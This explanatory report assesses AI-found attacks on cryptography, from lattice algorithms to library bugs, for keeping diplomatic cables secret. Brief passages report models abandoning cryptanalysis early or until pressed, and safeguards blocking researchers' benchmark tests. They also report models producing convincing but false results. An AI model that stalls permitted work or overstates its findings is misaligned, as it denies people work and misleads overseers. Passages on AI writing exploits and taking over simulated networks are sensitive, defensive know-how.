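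Regev had shown how to get further by using a Fourier transform to turn each sample into a random number, called a label, and a quantum bit whose state depends on *s* multiplied by that label. The machine then combines many of these quantum bits to reveal one bit of *s*. But it also keeps a record of which quantum bits it combined, and that record spoils the interference, much as a measurement would. To erase the record, the machine has to work out which numbers in a long list add up to a given total, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Simon claimed to have found another way to erase it.

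Within days, Apon found a gap in one of the supporting proofs. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms*, then showed that the algorithm itself was flawed, not just the proof. After its main measurement, Simon's algorithm uses only about the first third of the binary digits of each label. They proved that any algorithm of this type that discards this much of each label can guess a bit of *s* only negligibly better than chance. They had proved a narrower result themselves and found the general one in conversation with an OpenAI model, which also helped them write a computer-checkable proof.

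Simon has not withdrawn the claim. In October he replied that the refutation overlooks a selection step, in which the algorithm keeps only the groups of quantum bits whose measurements are all zero. Fernandez answers that this step can't make the algorithm work. If one attempt in a million passes, selection can increase the algorithm's advantage over guessing by a factor of about a million at most, and an exponentially small advantage would still be negligible after that increase. That reply looks convincing, because an algorithm that discards nearly all its attempts isn't efficient.

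If correct, Simon's claim would have most directly weakened schemes based on unstructured lattices, including FrodoKEM, the cautious choice. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster algorithm for a variant of the same problem. But the algorithm needs far more samples than a lattice can supply, so it does not improve on ordinary attacks.

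### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean 4, which helps because nobody can test the attack by running it. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that the machines the attack needs do not exist yet.

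A group of cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as quasi-polynomial. This means the running time is the input size *n* raised to a power that grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n*, whereas in polynomial time the power would be fixed. The running time still grows far more slowly than the exponential running time of earlier attacks.

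This is an asymptotic improvement, meaning that the new method wins once *n* is large enough. It may still lose badly at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)²:

| Degree *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>1,280</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>1,024</sup> | 2<sup>2,000</sup> |
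| 4,096 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> | 2<sup>2,880</sup> |
| 16,384 | 2<sup>16,384</sup> | 2<sup>3,920</sup> |

In this example, the new attack becomes the fastest at some value of *n* between 2,048 and 4,096, but ML-KEM stays in the first row at every security level because its designers strengthened it by raising the rank *k* and leaving *n* at 256. A higher rank also makes the new attack slower, because the exponent in its running time grows as some power of *k*. If that power were two, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would increase the number of steps from 2<sup>1,280</sup> to 2<sup>5,120</sup>.

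The review group estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations, on assumptions that favour the attacker. The group calls this scale "galactic". Trying every AES-256 key would take only 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, so a rival would do better to attack the cable's AES key directly than to use the new algorithm.

Ryan therefore advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce a mistake that exposes more than the attack does. He still wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the standards' keys. Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The review group recommends continuing the move to the new standards. Chowdhary (2026)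 reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that by 3 December, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI had joined the NSA in urging a quick transition.

### Will the attack improve?

The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the algorithm to improve soon but cannot say whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break a real key. They would matter to the embassy only if they brought the exponent down from well over 1,000 to around 100.

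The quasi-polynomial discrete-logarithm algorithm of 2013 is a worrying precedent, because it also looked harmless at first to some of the systems it concerned. One early analysis found that it had no effect on a particular curve rated at 128 bits of security. In 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel made the new techniques far more practical and estimated the same curve's security at about 59 bits.

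Between 2014 and 2017, mathematicians developed quantum algorithms that find fairly short vectors in ideal lattices, the most structured kind, in polynomial time. Those vectors were much too long to break Ring-LWE, the form of learning with errors that uses a single block, and Fernandez reports no attack on deployed key sizes from that work. The November algorithm is more serious because it applies directly to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

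The review group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, a much smaller theoretical gain than Anthropic's, but they run on ordinary computers.

A ministry can't wait to see how this turns out, because a rival can store today's packages and try to break them later. For cables that must stay secret for decades, the results favour unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on them, quantum or classical, and its other three papers strengthen the theory behind them. The review group considers this meaningful evidence, but how meaningful depends on how hard the models tried, since AI agents have given up too early on both AES and HAWK. The group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried against each system and how much effort they put in.

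## Who would find a break first, and whether it would stay secret

An AI company that finds a weakness in ML-KEM has good reasons to publish it, but a rival state can keep reading the embassy's cables if it keeps the weakness secret. The ministry's risk depends on how far ahead the rival's AI is at finding breaks and how long a break can stay secret.

### Why cryptanalysis suits AI

AI models tend to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answers, and code-breaking is one of them. A computer can test a key-recovery program on freshly generated keys without anyone having to read the program's reasoning, so even an inelegant method counts if it works.

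A model can also practise on easier versions of a cipher, made by removing rounds or shortening the key. The increases in difficulty between versions can be very uneven, though. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attacks on AES at roughly 2<sup>16</sup> operations for five rounds, 2<sup>40</sup> for six and 2<sup>100</sup> for seven, so a model that has mastered six rounds has no slightly harder version to try next.

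An AI would have few human rivals in finding a break, because each branch of post-quantum cryptography has few researchers and they mostly stop studying a design once it drops out of a competition. Some old candidates may be unbroken only because nobody tried very hard.

### What the models broke

Fluri and Shafran work at ETH Zurich, and some of their co-authors work at Anthropic. Their benchmark, released in July 2026, has 191 tasks, nearly all based on designs submitted to four NIST competitions. Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes with no known attack, or only attacks too slow for the test, and most of these also come in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains seven well-known ciphers, including AES, each with just enough rounds that the best known attack would take too much computation to run.

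The model gets the source code and writes an attack program. A separate machine holds the secret key and answers only the queries the rules allow. The test then runs the program again with fresh keys. When there are only two possible answers, the program must win at least 17 of 20 games, which would happen by luck in about one in a thousand tests.

| Share of schemes broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
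|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The last row overstates the models' success. Together they broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but only two of those schemes, SpoC and KINDI, had real design flaws. Ten of the other attacks exploited bugs in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification.

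The cipher SpoC mixes the secret key into an internal state and scrambles that state with a fixed, reversible procedure. If the message is empty, the cipher skips one scramble. The attacker asks for the encryption of an empty message and of a one-block message, and uses the results to work out the whole state after a single scramble. Running the procedure backwards then gives the key.

KINDI is a lattice method for agreeing on keys. Its designers left out the step in which an ML-KEM receiver rebuilds the ciphertext to check it, because they thought they had proved that only one ciphertext could lead to a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key, so an attacker can send altered ones, watch how the receiver reacts and gradually recover the private key. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published either flaw.

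No model broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE, although people had published practical attacks on all three. When the models fail, they generally identify the right weakness but run out of time to turn it into working code, and a rival state could give them more time.

The Korean signature scheme AIMer is a better test of originality, because the best attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. The attacker sees the results of using one secret with many public settings. The simpler of the two published methods needs about 109 settings. Mythos 5 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a trick that reduces this to about 24. But no model found the more powerful method, which was the human paper's main contribution.

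### MiniMax's results

In November 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that an internal model had gone further on Tier 2. In July the five models had broken two of the same targets, the hash function Blender and the post-quantum encryption method LOCKER, only through bugs in the sample code. MiniMax says its model broke the designs themselves. It found two inputs with the same Blender hash in at most 2.3 seconds on one processor core. For LOCKER, it cut the table needed for the attack from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds.

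The model also found collisions in Waterfall, another hash function, in 0.045 seconds, and recovered a working private key for ROLLO-I-128 in about six seconds. In the official code for DRS, a signature scheme, it found an "&" that should have been "&&", which let it forge signatures from the public key alone. MiniMax also claims forgeries or key recoveries against several recent peer-reviewed designs, and solutions to dozens of previously unsolved public challenges.

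These are the company's own claims, and none of the NIST candidates it names became a NIST standard. ROLLO already looked weak in 2020, when NIST dropped it after new algebraic attacks. Even so, if the results are right, a second developer needed only about four months to report breaks that the models in the July test had missed. A state can't assume that only one American company, or even only one country, will have this ability.

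### Attacks too expensive to check

A claimed break is much harder to check when nobody can run the attack. Matthew Green finds that models are better at producing convincing results than real ones, so an expert has to spend time on each one. The AI attack on seven-round AES took two people nearly a month to check. A proof in a language such as Lean helps, but someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the right theorem.

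Green says the models are useful up to some point and clueless just beyond it, but that this point is slowly moving outwards.

This bottleneck probably hurts defenders more than attackers. A rival that wants to read cables mainly needs attacks it can run, and it can check those by running them. A defender also needs to know about an attack that would take 2<sup>90</sup> operations, since that may be the first sign of one that takes 2<sup>60</sup>. The defender will receive many such warnings, some of them wrong, and replacing an algorithm because of a false alarm is expensive. The rival faces the same problem if its attack needs a huge machine or a quantum computer, because it would want to be sure of the mathematics before paying for the hardware.

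### What past secrets were worth

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after they learned of the attack. If the finder had said nothing, NIST might have made HAWK a standard. Defenders replace cryptography they know is broken, so a break keeps producing intelligence for as long as its owner can hide it.

The best-known example is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from German ciphers in the Second World War, including those of the Enigma machine. German investigators looked into suspicious losses several times and concluded that Enigma was safe. The British encouraged this mistake by sending aircraft to "discover" convoys they already knew about from decrypted messages. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, but their work became widely known only in 1974.

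A defender may change its system even if it doesn't suspect a break. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British could not read that traffic for about ten months. German codebreakers were also reading a British cipher that protected Atlantic convoys. Decrypted German messages revealed this to the British, who replaced the cipher in June 1943.

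Agencies have also kept mathematical discoveries secret in peacetime. In 1974 the IBM team designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard before AES, discovered differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a difference between two plaintexts passes through a cipher's rounds. The NSA knew the technique too. IBM kept quiet after talking to the agency because, as the designer Don Coppersmith explained in 1994, publication would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries. Until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, most designers outside a few secretive organisations did not know to defend against it. The technique needed eight chosen plaintexts to break the four-round version of FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese team had published in 1987.

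GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had a shorter lead with public-key encryption. Its researcher James Ellis showed around 1970 that it was possible, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks invented what is essentially RSA. Outsiders published the general idea in 1976 and RSA in 1977, without knowing of the British work, which GCHQ revealed only in 1997. The secret lead lasted about four years for RSA and 16 for differential cryptanalysis. These cases are a biased sample because they leave out discoveries that are still secret.

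A break is easier to hide when a rival uses it to read messages than to forge them. Decrypting a recorded cable leaves no trace on the sender's equipment, so the sender would have to infer the break from the rival's behaviour. A forgery leaves evidence that investigators can examine, as happened after security researchers found Flame in 2012. Flame was a spying program that posed as a Microsoft update with the help of a forged certificate. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptanalyst, studied the certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of a known attack on the hash function MD5.

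### Clues and rumours in November 2026

An AI company that publishes research may find it harder to hide a break than Bletchley Park did. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* describes a panic set off by two small events. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. Hours later, an organiser of a workshop at MIT changed the title of a past session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". People on social media concluded that a company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim.

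The guess about RSA appears to have been wrong, but the clues pointed to a real discovery about lattices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson wrote on 24 November that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were withholding one or more cryptographic "bombshells". He later struck the comment through. The comment is evidence of what well-connected people were hearing, but not of what the companies had.

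A new factoring record doesn't necessarily mean that someone has found a new mathematical shortcut. In September Steve Weis of Anthropic used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which The Straits Times says took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, factoring a number of that size takes only about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number broken in 2020. A well-funded team could have done it with existing mathematics.

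### The warnings of 2 December 2026

In one of two statements the US government issued on 2 December, the NSA said that AI companies had reported new findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called these findings, alongside potential advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told operators of national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

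The NSA issued the other statement jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. This statement also confirmed the disclosures but said they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies reached this view with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies also expected criminals and hostile states to acquire similar AI.

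Neither statement identified the affected algorithms. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, reports that the NSA also did not name the companies or say whether the discoveries went beyond published ones. An unnamed US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, but would not say which companies were involved, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

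The two statements are compatible. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. An attack could still work today against a few systems, or threaten many systems but not yet be practical to run. The NSA was also addressing people who must keep secrets for decades. If an attack reduced an encryption method from 112 bits of security to 90, bank customers would be in no danger this year, but a ministry would have to replace the method and assume that rivals would eventually read the messages they had already recorded.

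The NSA's technical guidance is weak evidence of what the agency knows. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, without calling any of them broken. For systems that operators cannot upgrade yet, it suggests longer keys for older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary measure. That would be odd advice if the NSA knew a fast way to factor numbers of any size. A smaller advance against shorter keys would fit better, but so would an advance against something else entirely, since none of the listed methods had NSA approval for these systems anyway.

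In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is a fair reading of the public record. Officials who knew of a serious break would still have a reason to stay vague, because naming the algorithm would tell every rival which one to attack with AI. Anthropic's model stopped working on AES until a researcher insisted that it continue, so just knowing that a flaw exists could save an attacker much wasted effort. The vagueness also leaves other governments unsure which algorithms to replace first.

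### Could a defender with weaker AI find the same flaws?

There is some hope that a break would not stay secret, because different models can find the same one. Mythos 5 and the weaker Sonnet 5 both found the attack on SpoC. Those two models come from one company, so they may work in similar ways, but models from two different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke nearly two thirds of the Tier 1 schemes. The ministry also benefits from every flaw that anyone else publishes.

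However, the gap between models widens on harder targets. On the hardest weakened versions in Tier 2, Mythos 5 found real cryptanalytic attacks on about eight schemes, while each of the other models found about one. Breaking ML-KEM would presumably be harder still, so a rival with the best AI could be the only one to find a break for some time. The rival also needs only one flaw, and a weaker model's failure to find any is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

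A state without its own leading AI company may also need a foreign company's permission to test its ciphers with the best tools. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they used Mythos 5 only through their colleagues at Anthropic. CBS News notes that any new attacks the AI companies discover could be stolen, so a rival might get them without permission.

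Even a short delay can be damaging. Suppose the rival finds a practical attack on ML-KEM in 2030, the ministry's AI finds it a year later, and replacing the algorithm takes another four years. The rival can read five years of new cables, along with all the older ones it recorded.

### Does better AI also make better ciphers?

Symmetric ciphers probably keep state communications secure against a superhuman AI adversary. A designer can have an AI attack versions of a cipher with few rounds, then add enough rounds to leave a wide margin. But the designer bases that margin on the attacks their own AI can find, and the rival's AI may have found better ones.

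A weaker state could borrow a cipher from a stronger ally, but the cipher may protect its messages from everyone except that ally. The history of DES shows how this could happen. DES resisted differential cryptanalysis well because its designers had prepared for the attack, which its users had never heard of. But its keys had only 56 bits, which the NSA had persuaded IBM was enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

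Public-key methods are more difficult to repair, because AI can't make an easy problem hard. If AI breaks the few existing families, designers will need a new trapdoor, which will have no record of surviving attack. AI can still catch some mistakes before anyone relies on them. The false proof in KINDI's submission went publicly unnoticed for years, and a model found the error in a single benchmark task.

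A ministry with a weaker model may get more from it by checking software than by looking for new mathematics. Ten of the 14 full-strength breaks in CryptanalysisBench needed only a bug in the code.

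## Flaws in cryptographic software and in the devices that run it

A rival that can't break AES or ML-KEM may still find a mistake in the program an embassy uses to run them. Schneier wrote in 2016 that "math has no agency". Someone has to turn it into software, and the software depends on an operating system, a processor, a network and its users. A mistake in any of these can expose a diplomatic cable even if the mathematics is sound.

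### How sound mathematics fails in code

Most programs get their encryption from a library, a collection of code that many programs share. The best known is OpenSSL, which protects a large part of the web. From 2012 to 2014 it contained a flaw called Heartbleed. Either side of a connection could ask the other to repeat a short message, to confirm that it was still connected. The request included the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, sometimes including its private key.

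Heartbleed was a memory error. Most of these libraries are written in C, which lets a program read or write beyond the space it has reserved for a piece of data. Reading too far can leak a key, and writing too far can let an attacker take over the machine.

Other mistakes cause software to skip a check. In 2014 Apple discovered that a duplicated line of code made iPhones and Macs skip the step that verifies a server's signature. Everything else worked, including the encryption, so users noticed nothing. But an impostor could have posed as the server, agreed on a key with a user's device, and decrypted the traffic.

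Some protocols also let an attacker make both sides use weaker settings. In the 1990s, American export rules limited foreign customers to short keys, and many servers still accepted those keys twenty years later. In the Logjam attack of 2015, an attacker between a browser and a server altered their opening messages so that they agreed on a 512-bit key exchange. After a week of computation on one prime number that many servers shared, the researchers who found the attack could break individual connections in about a minute.

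A program can compute the right answer and still leak the key through how long it takes to run. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) reports three rounds of emergency patches for timing leaks in the reference software for ML-KEM.

### How one reused value undoes a cipher

AES usually encrypts a long message by producing a stream of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the text. The stream depends on the key and on a one-time value that must never repeat under that key, because two messages would then get the same stream.

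Letters make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the stream is a list of numbers that shift each letter forward through the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and the embassy uses the same list twice:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | 7 | 19 | 3 | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| First message | A | C | C | E | P | T |
| First ciphertext | H | V | F | A | A | Y |
| Second message | R | E | J | E | C | T |
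| Second ciphertext | Y | X | M | A | N | Y |

The rival subtracts the first ciphertext from the second, letter by letter. The stream cancels, leaving 17, 2, 7, 0, 13 and 0, which are the distances between the letters of the two plaintexts. If the first decision later becomes public, the rival adds these numbers to ACCEPT and gets REJECT without needing the key. With longer messages, it can often recover both texts by guessing a likely word in one and seeing whether the other becomes readable.

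In AES-GCM, a very common way of using AES, a repeated value also lets the rival forge messages. Repetition can do even more damage in elliptic-curve signatures, because it exposes the private key. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, and an attacker who has two signatures made with the same number can solve two equations to find both that number and the key. Sony used the same number for every signature on PlayStation 3 software, and in 2010 hackers worked out how to get its key.

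### What AI has found in the libraries

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in the world's most popular cryptographic libraries. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple set-up. The model rated each file of a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then read the most promising files, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote reports, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. One of the flaws they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash the machine remotely.

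Some of the library flaws let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. Carlini and colleagues class them as logic errors, in which the program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. Older automatic tools mostly look for crashes, so they tend to miss these errors. The lack of a crash also makes a model's report of a logic error harder to confirm than its report of a memory error.

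The clearest example is wolfSSL, a library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the library's list of 21 flaws fixed on 8 April, which credits Anthropic or a partner firm working with Claude with finding eight. The most serious was a missing check on the size of the hash that a signature covers, which let attackers forge certificates. Another repeated a one-time value in the Korean cipher ARIA, which few users have installed. A third let an attacker shorten the tag that reveals tampering from 16 bytes to one, so that a random forgery would pass once in 256 tries instead of once in 2<sup>128</sup>.

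The security company AISLE used its own AI system to find three flaws in OpenSSL in August 2025. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company's claim to have discovered all twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. AISLE adds that some had been in the code for decades. However, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits a researcher from another firm for at least one of the twelve.

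The time taken to fix the flaws varied a good deal between libraries. The dates for the certificate flaws in wolfSSL and Botan, another library, come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* and *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*. The last row shows a flaw that OpenSSL (2026) rated high severity because it might let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine.

| Flaw | Found by | Reported | Fixed | Days |
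|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flaws in OpenSSL | AISLE | 9–16 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 45–52 |
| AES code in OpenSSL | AISLE, then Anthropic | 6 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 91 |
| Certificate check in wolfSSL | Anthropic | 26 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 13 |
| Certificate check in Botan | Anthropic | 27 March 2026 | 6 April 2026 | 10 |
| Signed messages in OpenSSL | Anthropic | 27 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 43 |

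While a fix is pending, a rival can find the same flaw. The second row shows that this is a realistic worry, because Anthropic independently found that flaw 63 days after AISLE reported it and four weeks before it was fixed. In this case it hardly mattered, because OpenSSL rated the flaw as low severity. A first fix can also fail. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL* describes how another of the library's certificate checks could still be bypassed after a repair.

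Most software gets repaired much more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, about one in eight. It says that people can't check, report and repair flaws as fast as its models find them. However, the security company VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview choose 40 old, repaired flaws in Linux and try to write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to gain control) for each. It succeeded with more than half. An embassy that waits months to install an update may therefore be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

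### When the rival controls the device

A rival may instead take over the phone or computer on which an official reads messages. In May 2022 the Spanish government announced that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and Defence Minister Margarita Robles a year earlier. The first intrusion into Sánchez's phone took about 2.6 gigabytes of data. In December 2021, Reuters had reported that Pegasus had infected the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters related to the country.

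Pegasus reads messages after apps such as Signal have decrypted them, so it doesn't need to break their encryption. It can also switch on the microphone. One version infected iPhones through a message that the owner never had to open. The message carried a file disguised as a GIF, which exploited a flaw in the code for an old image format. Google's researchers found that the file used more than 70,000 logical operations to simulate a small computer in the phone's memory.

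Attacks like that used to need a team of rare specialists. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning. With some help, the model also combined several browser and system flaws into a web page that gives an attacker access to the core of any visitor's operating system. In tests on known Firefox flaws, it wrote 181 working exploits, while the previous model wrote two in several hundred attempts.

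The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't use any of them to take over a machine from outside, because of the system's layered defences. It did take full control of Linux machines on which it already had an ordinary user's access.

An attacker who takes over one computer must still reach another if that is where the diplomatic cables are stored. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can attack a whole network. In its test *The Last Ones*, the model must complete 32 steps on a simulated corporate network, from exploring it to taking full control. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never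 finished.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A ministry with alert staff should be harder to attack. But a 30 percent success rate is enough for a rival that can try many networks, and a superhuman adversary would by definition do better.

### Proving that the code is right

Testing a program shows only that it works on the inputs tried, while a machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. This matters in cryptography, where a program has to split numbers of 255 bits or more into pieces small enough for the processor to handle and pass carries between them. If a carry goes wrong for one input in 2<sup>64</sup>, a billion random tests will almost certainly miss the error, but a rival that reads the code might work out which input to send.

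HACL\* is a library of verified cryptography that Firefox has used since 2017. Its developers work roughly as follows:

1. They write a specification, a slow and simple program that follows the published standard as closely as possible.
2. They write a fast version for real use.
3. For each function in the fast version, they state what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards.
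4. A proof checker confirms that the fast version always gives the same answer as the specification, stays within its own memory, and never lets a secret decide which instructions run or which memory addresses it reads.
5. A tool translates the fast version into C, which other programmers can use.

The checker rejects the code if any step of the proof is missing. Heartbleed could not have passed, because the developers would have had to prove that a message's stated length never exceeded its actual length.

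ML-KEM has verified implementations too, although "verified" can mean different things. In mlkem-native, automatic tools prove that the C code never reads or writes outside its allotted memory, and separate proofs show that some of the hand-written assembly computes the right function. The memory proofs rule out bugs like Heartbleed in the C code but don't establish that it implements ML-KEM correctly.

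### What the proofs leave out

A proof that software meets its specification does not protect users if the specification is wrong. In early 2026, Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, reported 16 bugs in Cryspen's libraries, including some in the formal specifications. One function rejected 75 percent of valid signatures, another encrypted messages but silently dropped the tag that reveals tampering, and one program accepted any certificate. Much of the faulty code was outside the verified parts, but customers run both.

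Compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, can introduce errors after the proof is complete. In 2024 a researcher found that Clang, a widely used compiler, could rearrange carefully written ML-KEM code so that its running time revealed the secret. A verified compiler or a proof about the final machine code avoids this problem, but both take more work.

The proof also assumes that the processor works as documented. In 2019, the random-number instruction on some new AMD processors returned the same value on every call until AMD released a fix. A flawless program that relied on that instruction alone would have generated the same keys every time.

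### Can AI write the proofs?

Such proofs have been rare mainly because they take so much labor. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years and was completed in 2009. wolfSSL has about two million lines, so proving all of it correct at the same rate would take about 4,600 person-years.

AI is well suited to formally verifying cryptographic software because the proof checker rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. As with AI proofs in mathematics, a person still has to confirm that the AI proved the right thing, here by reading the specification.

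Published evidence suggests that AI models do poorly at cryptographic proofs, but that evidence is old. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on explaining, writing, completing, translating and repairing formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes. The best, Claude 3.5, scored 48.7 out of 100, and the models were weakest at writing descriptions from scratch. Claude 3.5 is nearly two years older than Mythos Preview. Models that can write machine-checkable proofs of new mathematical theorems would presumably do much better, though verifying large programs is different work from finding one clever argument.

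Memory-safe languages such as Rust block most code that could read or write outside its own memory, and using one takes less work than a full proof. About 12 of the 21 flaws in the wolfSSL list were memory errors that such a language would largely have prevented. But the critical flaw was a missing check, a mistake programmers can make in any language. Rust also allows marked exceptions for code that must handle memory directly. Carlini and colleagues found a memory flaw in such an exception in a product written in a memory-safe language.

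### A device small enough to check

Proofs help only if the rival can't bypass the verified code, so defenders try to keep plaintext away from anything they can't verify. Suppose the embassy uses three computers. An officer types the cable on the first, which encrypts it and sends the ciphertext to the second through a data diode, an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The second computer, which is online, exchanges ciphertext with the ministry and sends incoming cables through another diode to the third, which decrypts and displays them.

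The rival may take over the online computer, but it will find only ciphertext there. A malicious message might infect the third computer, but that machine has no outgoing link through which to send plaintext. The first computer holds plaintext and has an outgoing link, but it has no incoming link through which the rival could attack it.

The arrangement's weak points are the items staff carry in by hand. In 2008 an infected USB stick in a military laptop let spyware into classified American networks. Public-key methods are also awkward to use here, because the first computer must somehow receive the ministry's public key. The arrangement therefore works best with keys that both ends received in advance. It does not prevent leaks through sound, radio waves or power use.

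### Can defenders run out of bugs to fix?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, because defenders can find and fix flaws before releasing their code. Schneier thinks it is unclear who will win. The outcome probably depends on how much code there is and how often it changes.

Suppose a small cryptographic program contains ten flaws, and each full search by the ministry's AI has an even chance of finding any given one. After ten searches, the expected number of flaws left is about 0.01. But as with ciphers, no number of searches will find a flaw that is too subtle for the ministry's model. Something like this happened at wolfSSL, which was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models, none of which found the flaw that Mythos Preview later found.

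If the specification is right and the hardware works correctly, a formally verified program gives the right answer for every input, so a more intelligent rival has no bugs to find in it. This makes verification much more valuable than bug-hunting to a state with weaker AI, which may miss bugs that its rival can find.

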